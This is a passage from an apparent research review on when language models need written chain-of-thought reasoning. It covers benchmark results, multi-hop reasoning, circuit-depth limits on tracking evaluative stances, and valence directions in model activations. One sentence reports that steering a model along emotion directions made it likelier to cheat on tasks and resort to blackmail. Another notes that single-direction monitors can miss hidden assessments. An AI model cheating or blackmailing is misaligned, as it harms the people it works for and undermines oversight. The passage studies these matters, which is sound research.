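According to Kurtulush, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that CoT helped mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning, although early work had treated it as a general improvement. The paper combined results from more than 100 other papers with its own experiments on 14 models and 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, 95 per cent of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Much of the benefit came from carrying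 out symbolic steps rather than planning them, and dedicated solvers carried out those steps better.

Kurtulush found a similar pattern in three open models from 2024. The test used 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and all 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with CoT.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
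| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Chain of thought added 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics benchmarks and 0 to 4.6 points on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Kurtulush had predicted that it would lower multiple-choice scores. An early draft seemed to confirm this because of a scoring error, and the loss disappeared once the error was fixed. The scoring program had taken the first capital letter from A to D in each response as the answer, so it recorded A when a model discussed the options in order.

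On HumanEval, CoT lowered the smallest model's score by 28.7 points and raised the other two models' scores by 9.1 and 23.2. Kurtulush does not explain the drop. This comparison is weak evidence about single-pass ability, because the models could write up to 256 tokens in the direct condition, and a program is itself a series of written steps. Oddly, the 7B model also beat the 32B model when both wrote code directly. Formatting may still be affecting these scores, as it did in an earlier draft, where stray markers in the output broke working programs and cut the 32B model's direct score to 15.9 per cent.

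All three models are small by current standards. Newer models can probably do more without written steps, judging by Claude Opus 4.5's scores in Redwood Research's filler test.

### Accuracy by number of steps

Kurtulush also sorted the mathematics problems by how many steps they take, counting calculator operations for GSM8K and equations for MATH. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B, in per cent:

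| Steps | GSM8K, no CoT | GSM8K, CoT | MATH, no CoT | MATH, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

Problems with more steps might simply be harder in every way, but then accuracy with CoT should fall sharply too, and it hardly does. On GSM8K, the model does about as well on problems with two or three steps as on those with one, and then loses two-thirds of its accuracy. That is what we would expect if it could fit about three operations into its direct answer but not five. The last GSM8K row covers only 14 problems, so 7.1 per cent is one correct answer. (The paper has a similar breakdown for HumanEval, but its no-CoT figures average out to the withdrawn 15.9 per cent.)

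Kurtulush explains the pattern by assigning GSM8K and MATH to the P-complete problems, MMLU and ARC to TC0, and HumanEval to L. This can't be literally right, because complexity classes are about inputs of unlimited length, while a benchmark is a finite list that a lookup table could answer. Even the set of all word problems with at most eight arithmetic operations wouldn't be P-complete, because each operation is in TC0 and eight constant-depth circuits in a row still have constant depth. The results show where these trained models stop being able to answer in a single pass, which the theorems don't predict.

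The more detailed labels, which matched each benchmark to a single basic computation, did worse. Kurtulush had matched ARC, for example, to sparse parity (checking whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s). Another model, Gemma-2-27B, then independently labelled about 200 questions from each benchmark. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.293, below the target of 0.7. The labels matched for 96 per cent of GSM8K questions but only 1.5 per cent of ARC questions, most of which Gemma classed as factual recall.

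High scores without CoT may also come from memory. When ARC-Challenge came out in 2018, no system scored significantly above the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. Kurtulush's models scored 82 to 95 per cent on it without CoT. Newer models are far better, but they have probably seen many of these questions in training and can recall an answer without reasoning. The small effect of CoT on ARC and MMLU therefore doesn't establish that the questions need little reasoning.

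Memorization is a weaker explanation for the mathematics results. Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and CoT still added 60 to 65 points. The 32B model may have memorized some of the original answers, because its accuracy without CoT fell from 39.9 per cent on GSM8K to 30.4 per cent on GSM-Symbolic. Kurtulush acknowledges that CoT gives the model both more computation and a place to write results, and the test had no condition with filler tokens to separate the two effects.

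### Combining two facts

Answering "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires two facts, and the model can't look up the second until it has the first. Researchers call each fact a hop and the entity that links them (here, Steven Spielberg) the bridge entity. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined the two facts, since *Jaws* and 1946 may have appeared in the same training article. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) says it is unclear whether models break such questions into steps or store the combined relation.

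A good test of whether models can reason without written steps has to exclude answers that come from stored associations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text. They give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because the country often appears near her name.

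In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. They dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, and kept a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact. With reasoning off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two remembered facts 37 to 64 per cent of the time. With four or more facts, they succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time. The models may still have used shortcuts for some two-fact questions, because a web page can mention two entities that Wikidata doesn't link.

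The same models did much better when the prompt supplied the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models were right every time with two facts and at least 94 per cent of the time with three. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81 per cent with four facts, 58 per cent with five and 29 per cent with six.

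Current models can follow a short chain of facts without written steps when the facts are in the prompt, but have trouble when they must recall them from their weights. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that a network often retrieves the bridge entity, which links one fact to the next, but its higher layers then don't use it. One possible reason is the order of the layers. Suppose a network works out "Spielberg" at layer 40, but retrieves birth years at layers 15 to 25. Those earlier layers can't use the name unless the network writes it out. If the birth year is in the prompt, an attention head above layer 40 can still look it up.

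Questions with the same number of hops can differ in difficulty. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 open models a list of links among 50 to 60 points and asked about the points exactly one, two or three links from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a neighbour of the start 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. A random guess would be right about 15 per cent of the time, since roughly eight points in such a graph are two links away. A Wikidata chain has one way forward at each step, whereas here the model has to consider several routes and exclude points it can reach in fewer links.

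### Composition that training didn't supply

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled all the training data by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy. The training text could also include combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for one group of people, but it contained only single facts for the other group.

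Models whose training text contained only single facts answered about 97 per cent of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1 per cent of two-fact questions. The best mixture of combined facts in the training text raised accuracy on two-fact questions to 76 per cent for people in the first group whom the researchers had left out of fine-tuning. Accuracy for the second group stayed at about 1 per cent under every mixture. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. In a separate comparison, a model six times as large did no better.

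The largest of these models had only 774 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to models thousands of times larger. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a more mixed result for larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on invented facts, the models couldn't combine two of these facts without written steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The invented fact can't have appeared alongside the answer in earlier training, so these successes are strong evidence that the models combined the facts. They are also compatible with Karmim and colleagues' finding, because the real entity had probably appeared in training in many contexts that combined facts.

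### Longer texts and the "accuracy cliff"

Wan and colleagues varied the number of hops and the length of the text containing the facts. As in Chen, Peng and Wu's lower bound, the first fact the model needed always came after all the others. The table shows F1 scores for Qwen3-14B, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Hops | Direct, 500 tokens | CoT, 500 tokens | Direct, 10,000 tokens | CoT, 10,000 tokens |
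|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

In short texts, chain of thought removes almost all of the effect of extra hops. In long texts, it only delays the failure, which suggests that finding the right facts among many similar ones is a separate difficulty. The scores for direct answers might be lower if the prompt had fully prevented the model from writing out steps.

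Wan and colleagues describe the decline as an "accuracy cliff" and offer a formula for it. If β is the information a task demands and C is the information that the model's output can carry, both in bits, then

accuracy ≤ (C + 1)/β whenever β > C + 1

They model the demand as β = β₀ + α·L·γ^(h−1), where L is the text's length and h is the number of hops. "Single-pass" in their title means one call to the model, including any reasoning the model writes, so the formula doesn't describe a single forward pass.

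The theory behind it is also weak. Wan and colleagues define β in their theorem as the uncertainty that remains about the answer given the question and the text. In these tests the text settles the answer, so β is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. They instead fitted β₀, α, γ and C to the scores, separately for each prompting method. The resulting curves summarize the data well, but the decline they describe is gradual in places. In texts of 500 tokens, scores for direct answers fall from 1.00 to 0.78 to 0.70 before the larger drop to 0.26.

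### Stopping a chain partway

To test what the written steps contribute, Garcia had two Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 GSM8K problems, cut each chain off after a given number of steps, and asked for the answer immediately. In a second version, Garcia supplied the opening steps of a correct solution to each of 100 problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Steps available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Full chain |
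|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, its own chain | 1.5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 56 |
| 7B model, its own chain | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| Correct chain supplied | 2 | 5 | 27 | 53 | 77 | 99 |

The 3B model's accuracy rose from 14 per cent after the second step to 56 per cent with the full chain, with a small dip at the fourth step. About 4 per cent as many answers were correct after one step as after the full chain. So for most of these problems, the models did not already have an answer they could give at the start.

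The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. The 7B model scored only 49 per cent with its full chain, compared with 91.1 per cent in Kurtulush's test of the same model on GSM8K, so something about Garcia's procedure probably lowered its accuracy. Part of the last increase may come from copying the answer stated in the chain. When Garcia gave models correct working that ended with a wrong answer, three models of about 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer at least 98 per cent of the time. Copying can't explain the earlier gains, which mostly come before the chain states a final answer.

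### Predicting when a model can skip its reasoning

The benefit of CoT varies between questions as well as between benchmarks, so a system that could recognize the easy ones would save a lot of writing. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained a small network to predict a model's final answer from its activations. They let the model write the first five tokens of its reasoning and measured how spread out the prediction was over 20 possible answer tokens:

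H = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ / log 20

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of answer i. H is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1 if all 20 are equally likely. If H fell below a threshold at any of the five tokens, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer in instant mode.

With a threshold of 0.1, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2 per cent of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and 12.4 per cent of those in MMLU. It skipped on only 1.2 per cent of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and never on parity, where its instant answers were close to random. Across all 12 tasks, it skipped its reasoning on 2.8 per cent of questions, and average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. Doubling the threshold raised the share skipped to 6.2 per cent and the accuracy loss to 0.37 points.

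These percentages probably understate how often the model didn't need CoT. The method skips CoT only when an early signal is very clear, and Xu and colleagues found that this signal usually predicted the right answer less accurately than the model's own instant answer did. In Kurtulush's test, smaller or older models lost at most 4.6 points on MMLU when they skipped CoT on every question. The skipping method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't yet work for open-ended questions.

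## How much computation an evaluative stance takes

"In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" has an answer that anyone can look up. "Does the company deserve the praise in this review?" calls for an evaluative stance, and a model may need written steps for one part of that work but not for the rest. An evaluation has four parts:

1. Establish the grounds, such as whether the company knew that its batteries were failing.
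2. Give each ground a positive or negative weight.
3. Combine the weights.
4. State a verdict, such as "deserved" or "undeserved".

Establishing the grounds can take as much depth as any factual question. A model that prefers the cup with the ball still has to follow every swap. Weighting the grounds usually takes little depth, because a feed-forward layer can act as a lookup table that turns "sold a faulty battery" into a negative number, and it can do this for all the grounds at once. Stating the verdict means comparing a total with a cutoff and choosing a token. The depth needed to combine the weighted grounds depends on the rule for combining them.

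### Three shallow ways to combine

The simplest rule is a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose a model considers five possible grounds for praising the battery company:

| Possible ground | Weight | True here? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replaced the battery the same day | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| It charged nothing for the new one | +2 | Yes | +2 |
| It apologized | +2 | No | 0 |
| It sold a battery that failed within a week | −3 | Yes | −3 |
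| It had known about the fault for months | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The total is −2, so with a cutoff of zero the praise is undeserved. A single majority gate can compute this verdict. Each ground gets a number of wires equal to the size of its weight, and NOT gates flip the wires of the negative ones. Six of the 16 wires are then on, and the gate needs at least nine to output 1. If the company had not known about the fault, five more wires would be on and the praise would be deserved. Finding out whether it knew might require tracing a long series of emails, but weighing the grounds takes the same few gates however long that search is.

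Grounds can also interact. A quick replacement might earn less credit if the company knew about the fault all along. A circuit can handle this by giving pairs of grounds their own weights. A hundred grounds form 4,950 pairs, and the circuit can check all of them at once before it adds up the weights. With only five grounds, each either present or absent, a 32-row table can represent any rule for combining them.

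A circuit can apply a strict priority order in parallel, although the order looks more serial. Suppose a shop is choosing between two replies to a customer and cares first about legality, then honesty, then cost. A person would go down the list until the replies differ, but a circuit can check every principle at the same time. Reply A wins on honesty, for instance, if it is more honest than B and the two are equally legal. A is the better reply if it wins on any principle this way. The circuit needs only a few levels of AND, OR and NOT gates, however many principles there are.

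The third rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Suppose option A could turn out to be worth 9, 8 or 1, option B 5, 4 or 4, and option C 10, 3 or 2. The worst cases are 1, 4 and 2, so the rule picks B. A shallow circuit can find each worst case by comparing all pairs of outcomes within an option at once, and then compare the worst cases in the same way. A shallow circuit can also choose the option with the highest expected value if the model has the probabilities, because TC0 circuits can multiply and add.

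A trained model may still weigh considerations badly, just as it may fail at multiplication, so a poor verdict in instant mode is weak evidence that the weighing needed more layers.

### Looking further ahead

Evaluating a move in a game means applying the worst-case rule repeatedly. A move wins if, for every reply, there is a further move that wins whatever the next reply is, and so on. If the prompt lists how each line of play ends, a formula built from AND ("for every reply") and OR ("there is a move") gives the value of the first move.

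Barrington's method from the cups game turns such a formula into a list of permutations of five objects. A tree that looks ten moves ahead, with two choices at each move, has 1,024 endings and becomes a list of about a million permutations. *Boolean Formulas, NC1, and M-Programs* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) also shows how to turn a list of permutations back into a formula. Judging a move from an explicit game tree is therefore as hard as the five-object permutation problem. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it for trees of every depth.

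The difficulty comes from looking further ahead, however many moves there are at each point. A tree four moves deep, for example, takes four levels of gates. In a real position, though, the model isn't given a tree. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ten moves ahead means about 590 trillion lines of play, too many for any model to write out, so it has to estimate the position's value instead.

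Judging a policy by its effects raises a similar problem. The policy is a series of actions that each change the state of the world, and it is as good as the state it leads to. If there are finitely many states, this is a finite-state machine. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that reinforcement learning researchers call such machines deterministic Markov models. As in the cups game, the number of layers needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of actions.

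Some long chains of effects take far less computation to evaluate. Suppose a policy raises or lowers a reservoir by one level each month, except that a full reservoir can't rise and an empty one can't fall. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers of a slightly modified transformer are enough for any number of months. The network finds the last time the reservoir was full or empty and adds up the changes since then. So a policy with a long chain of effects is hard to judge only when no such shortcut can summarize how the effects combine. If the state can also grow without limit, as in a detailed model of an economy, following the chain can be as hard as evaluating a circuit, and the transformer would probably have to write out the effects as it went.

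### Balancing judgments against principles

People often test a moral principle against particular cases and adjust whichever seems less secure. The philosopher John Rawls called the end point of this process reflective equilibrium. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turn it into a mathematical problem. The elements are principles and judgments, and the task is to divide them into an accepted set and a rejected set. A positive constraint links two elements that support each other, and it is satisfied if both are accepted or both rejected. A negative constraint links two that conflict, and it is satisfied if exactly one is accepted. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one that maximizes

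W = the sum of the weights of all satisfied constraints

Take two principles, "lying is always wrong" and "do the least harm", and two judgments, "it is wrong to lie to a customer about a faulty battery" and "it is right to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding". The weights here are made up:

| Principle | Judgment | Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is always wrong | Wrong to lie to the customer | Positive | 2 |
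| Do the least harm | Wrong to lie to the customer | Positive | 3 |
| Do the least harm | Right to lie to the murderer | Positive | 3 |
| Lying is always wrong | Right to lie to the murderer | Negative | 3 |

Swapping the accepted and rejected sets never changes W, so something besides the constraints has to fix at least one element. If we take it as given that lying to the customer is wrong, the best division rejects "lying is always wrong" and accepts the other three elements, for a total of 9 out of 11; no division satisfies all four constraints.

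The number of possible divisions grows from 16 for four elements to 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, for 100 elements. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that maximizing coherence is NP-hard, using the NP-hard problem MAX CUT. MAX CUT asks how to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. It is the same as maximizing coherence when every constraint is negative and all the weights are equal.

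Because this problem is NP-hard, no chain of thought of polynomial length can always find the best division unless P = NP. The obstacle is the amount of work, not the number of dependent steps. A circuit could score every division at the same time and choose the best in a few more levels, but it would need exponentially many gates.

Easier versions can still need written steps. If some division satisfies every constraint, a model can find it by placing one element on a side and following the constraints, each of which determines where the next element goes. This requires finding paths through a graph, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't do for graphs of every size.

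Both people and models have to approximate. One method that Thagard and Verbeurgt describe accepts or rejects the elements one at a time and never revises a decision, much like a model that never revisits what it has written in its chain of thought. The result can depend on the order of the elements. If the method starts with the judgment about the customer and then considers "lying is always wrong", it accepts the principle, rejects lying to the murderer, and ends with a total of 8. If it instead considers "do the least harm" second and lying to the murderer third, it reaches 9.

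Another method represents each element as a unit in a small neural network and updates all the units together until they settle. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's experiments, this took fewer than 200 rounds even in networks with more than 150 propositions. Each round computes a weighted sum for every unit and limits it to a fixed range, which is roughly the work of one transformer layer. A forward pass might therefore fit some of the rounds, and a model could do more by writing down provisional conclusions and reconsidering them. The network can settle on a division that isn't the best.

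A third method guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the highest possible W, but that may not be enough to get the right verdict. In the lying example, the one-at-a-time method found a division with a total of 8, which is 89 per cent of the maximum, yet that division accepts "lying is always wrong" and the best division rejects it. Wright's *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* argues that Thagard and Verbeurgt's account of human reasoning rests on conceptual confusions. Whether or not their account is good psychology, their proof shows that nobody can count on a longer chain of thought to bring a large set of moral views into the best possible balance.

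### A stance revised step by step

Instead of weighing everything at the end, a model could form a stance at the start and revise it with each new consideration. This makes the stance a finite-state machine:

new stance = δ(old stance, new consideration)

Here δ is a fixed set of rules. Suppose the stance is either "approve" or "disapprove". Some considerations set the stance regardless of what came before, until a later one changes it. For example, proof of fraud sets it to "disapprove". Other considerations reverse the stance, such as the discovery that the last report described the opposite of what happened. The rest leave it unchanged.

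A transformer can work out the final stance without going through the considerations in order. One attention head can find the last consideration that set the stance directly, and another can count the reversals since then. If "approve" was followed by three reversals, the stance is now "disapprove". Liu and colleagues use a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to extend this method to many other machines. The theorem breaks a machine into parts that either remember the last setting or count in a cycle, and a transformer can handle each kind of part in a single layer. The number of layers depends on how many values the stance can have, not on how many considerations there are.

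The method works for machines that mathematicians call solvable. Barrington and Maciel define this with a procedure that starts from all the rearrangements of a set of values. As in Barrington's proof about the cups game, the procedure performs any two of them, one after the other, and then undoes them in the same order. If the order of the two matters, some rearrangement is left over. The procedure collects all these leftovers and everything that can be made by combining them, and then repeats on that smaller collection.

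| Number of values | Size of the collection at each stage |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 1 |
| 4 | 24, 12, 4, 1 |
| 5 | 120, 60, 60, 60, … |

With up to four values, the collection of permutations shrinks until only "change nothing" remains, which makes it solvable. With five, it stops shrinking at 60 permutations, which is why Barrington's proof requires five values.

Barrington and Thérien (1988) showed in *Finite monoids and the fine structure of NC^1* that constant-depth circuits with counting gates can track any solvable machine. TC0 includes all such circuits. *Logic Meets Algebra* explains that the problems that belong to non-solvable machines are NC1-complete.

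### Four values and five

None of these works discusses evaluative stances, but together they imply a limit. If a stance has at most four values, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can track it through any number of updates. The rules may merge values as well as rearrange them, but the rearrangements they contain involve at most four values, so the machine is solvable. If a stance has five values, the rules can encode the five-object permutation problem. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with five states and only two kinds of input, which together generate all 120 rearrangements. (Liu and colleagues say that the smallest non-solvable machine has 60 states, but their example has a state for each even permutation. Five states are enough to record where one ball is.)

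This derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The new stance depends only on the old one and the latest consideration, and the rules never change.
- Each consideration belongs to one of a fixed number of kinds, and the model can tell which without much work.
- For the hardness of five values, TC0 and NC1 differ, the network has about log n bits of precision, and the list of considerations can be arbitrarily long.

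The number of values includes anything else the rules depend on. For example, a stance with three values is a six-state machine if its rules also depend on whether the company has apologized.

A stance with five possible values can be easy to track if the rules for updating it are simple. On a scale from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve", a good report might move the stance up one place and a bad report down one, stopping at the ends. This is the reservoir problem again, which takes two layers. Tracking a ranking of five job applicants is harder if each report swaps two places, such as second and fifth. This is the cups game, though with four applicants a fixed number of layers is enough.

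A few values can hold a surprising amount of information about a long list. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, imagines a chimpanzee that follows a long script while looking at black and white squares and can remember only one symbol at a time. Barrington proved that with five possible symbols, a script of reasonable length can let the chimpanzee tell whether most of the squares are black, though it may have to return to the same square many times. Other researchers had conjectured that this was impossible.

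For lists of ordinary length, the difference between four and five values matters less. By the formula in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, 33 layers are enough for a hundred updates to any machine with a fixed number of states. Liu and colleagues' bound for solvable machines may be no lower at that length. For k values, their bound is an unspecified constant times k²·log k, which is 32 for four values if the logarithm is to base 2.

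Training can find such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every finite-state machine among them, including the one based on all permutations of five objects, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats as an open question when training leads to the constant-depth shortcuts instead of combining inputs in pairs or one after another.

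The learned shortcuts were also less reliable on sequences unlike those in training. A model trained to detect whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s did worse when the share of 1s was no longer about half, as it had been in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model counted the 1s and had learned to tell odd totals from even ones only for familiar totals. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. Transformers that wrote down each state, and whose attention favoured recent tokens, stayed accurate in both tests. A model might likewise track a stance correctly through a balanced list of considerations but make mistakes if nearly all of them pointed the same way. Writing the stance down could then help even if the network had enough layers to track it without doing so.

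### Do only the grounds need writing?

A chain of thought can contain grounds, such as "the company had known about the fault since March", or stances, such as "this counts heavily against the company". The common ways of combining grounds are shallow, so once the grounds are in the text, any later forward pass can weigh them from scratch. In these cases, the model doesn't have to write a stance before the verdict.

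The ranking of five applicants is a counterexample if TC0 and NC1 differ. The prompt already contains all the facts, so the only serial work is revising the stance, and for a long enough list of reports a model with a fixed number of layers has to write some of that work down. It could write the current ranking as it goes, or it could write the combined effect of each pair of reports, then of each pair of pairs, and apply the total to the original ranking at the end. So even in this case the model has to write intermediate results, but they don't have to be stances.

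Computation and evaluation are also hard to separate in other problems that need many sequential steps. In a game, whether a position is lost follows from the rules, but in a treaty negotiation between countries, "this position is bad for us" is an evaluation, and the model needs it to judge the move that led there. When a model balances judgments against principles, its intermediate results are the views it has accepted so far.

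A more serious objection is that in some evaluations, weighing can't be separated from fact-finding. An investigator's provisional stance often determines which facts to look for. For example, it may be worth reading a company's emails only if the company already looks careless. The model still doesn't have to write its stance down, because it can weigh the grounds it has found so far, decide what to look up next, and write down only the new fact. Some grounds are also partly evaluative. To establish that the company was negligent, a model has to judge how much care the company owed its customers. But that judgment may be another shallow combination of simpler grounds.

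The objection is harder to answer when the weights depend on the verdict. *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (Simon and Holyoak, 2002) reviews experiments on complex legal decisions in which people's views of ambiguous evidence shifted as they worked toward a coherent conclusion. Glöckner (2008) similarly found that people change the weight they give each clue as they judge, so that the clues form a coherent whole. If the weights and the verdict depend on each other, a single weighted sum can't settle the question. The evaluator has to revise them in turn, starting each round from the provisional stance reached in the one before. A later forward pass can't get that stance from the grounds alone without repeating the earlier rounds.

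These experiments describe how people judge, and people may make mistakes. A jury that reinterprets the evidence to fit its emerging verdict might judge better if it kept the weight of each piece of evidence fixed. A model needs to write out its reasoning only if the rounds don't fit into one forward pass, and a few rounds probably would. The objection still shows that a provisional stance can be a real step in the computation, so the thesis covers only evaluations with a shallow rule and weights that don't depend on the verdict.

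Scores on moral questions don't show how many evaluations are of that kind. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) found that every family of open models they tested was more accurate on moral scenarios when it wrote reasoning before its answer. But the written reasoning could have helped with the grounds, with weighing them, or with both.

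## How a stance persists without being written

After reading the battery review, a model may represent the company as careless before anyone asks for a verdict. It could use that assessment without writing it down, because attention at later tokens can retrieve it from the KV cache at any layer above the one that produced it. A stance persists this way only if the activations contain it and later computation uses it. Many researchers have found evaluative information in activations, but few have tested whether a later choice depends on the cached information.

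### Directions for good and bad

Most of this research looks for valence, which is how positive or negative something is. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, found a valence direction using nine short stories, one for each emotion category, such as anger or joy. They had language models paraphrase each story 50 times, averaged a model's activations for each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. In the open model Qwen3-4B, this direction separated positive from negative sentences in film reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, meaning that a random positive sentence scored higher than a random negative one 83 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on 5,000 labelled sentences did only slightly better, at 0.837.

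Claude Sonnet 4.5 has similar structure. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified 171 directions for emotion concepts in that model. Steering along them changed the model's preferences and made it more likely to cheat on tasks and resort to blackmail. The directions differed mainly along one axis, and an emotion's position on this axis correlated at 0.81 with how positive people rated it. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the analysis on two small open models and found peak correlations of 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 for Apertus-8B. They didn't steer these models, so their result shows that the information is present but not that the models use it.

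A model can classify a review as favourable without judging whether the company deserves the praise. A direction for preferences comes closer to an evaluative stance. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) describes one that Gilg and colleagues (2026) found. It predicts which of two options a model will choose, across different tasks and characters the model plays, and intervening on it can control the choice.

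### Where in the network valence appears

A stance that forms in a lower layer leaves later tokens more layers in which to use it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, looked for the relevant layers in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 100 sets of messages. In one set, a student reports being accepted to a PhD programme, being rejected, or just receiving an email about it. Venkatesh ran each model on the neutral message, replaced its activations in one layer with those from the good or bad version, and measured how far the next-word prediction moved towards words such as "congratulations" or "sorry". Good news had its largest effect 53 to 66 per cent of the way up the network, and bad news 14 to 27 per cent.

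This doesn't necessarily mean that models judge bad news earlier. Venkatesh points out that words such as "rejected" may be easier to recognize without much context. An early peak is also weak evidence of where the network evaluates anything, since changing the lowest layers is close to changing the words. The evidence for the good-news direction is stronger. Adding that direction to the activations for 50 neutral messages made the predicted next word more positive for at least 92 per cent of them in every model.

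The pattern varies across other models. In Apertus-8B (32 layers), the main emotion axis had almost no correlation with human valence ratings in the lower half of the network, but the correlation exceeded 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers), the correlation peaked at layer 16 and then fell. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) found the clearest valence direction around the middle of Llama and Mistral models, but near the last layer of models trained on the output of reasoning models.

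### Removing a valence direction

A model's activations can represent a stance in more than one direction. Radwan and colleagues removed their valence direction from Qwen3-4B's activations and trained a new sentiment classifier on what was left. Its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.909 for a classifier trained on the full activations, so nearly all the information about sentiment was also available in other directions.

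That doesn't show that the model ignores the valence direction, because the new classifier was free to rely on other directions instead. Radwan's later test, in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, didn't allow this. Radwan removed the direction at every layer and token while the model ran, and kept the classifier that had learned from the unaltered activations:

| Model | Accuracy before removal (%) | Accuracy after removal (%) |
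|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 50.5 |

Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average. Radwan interprets the larger drops from removing the valence direction as evidence that it has a causal role. But part of the loss could arise because removing a direction can shift the scores of all sentences, so that a classifier with a fixed cutoff puts too many of them on the same side. The classifier was also an outside tool, so neither experiment measured what the models themselves would have written about the reviews.

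The two results are compatible if the valence direction is one of several places where the network represents sentiment. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, give another reason to expect this. They trained a classifier to separate each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them. The distances were spread over about 17 dimensions for 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B, and over 9 to 14 dimensions for 16 emotions in Mistral-7B. Noise probably accounts for some of this, but a monitor that tracked only one valence direction could still miss part of a model's assessment.

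### Two zones and one hidden difference

Berg and Kaiser tested whether the cache can carry a preference that appears nowhere in the text. They first built a valence vector from short first-person passages, half about positive states such as relief and serenity and half about negative ones such as dread and frustration. They subtracted the negative passages' average activations from the positive passages' average, then removed ten directions along which neutral passages varied strongly. A dose of 1 adds this vector at the model's middle layer, and a dose of −1 subtracts it. They set the strength of a full dose separately for each model so that its writing stayed coherent.

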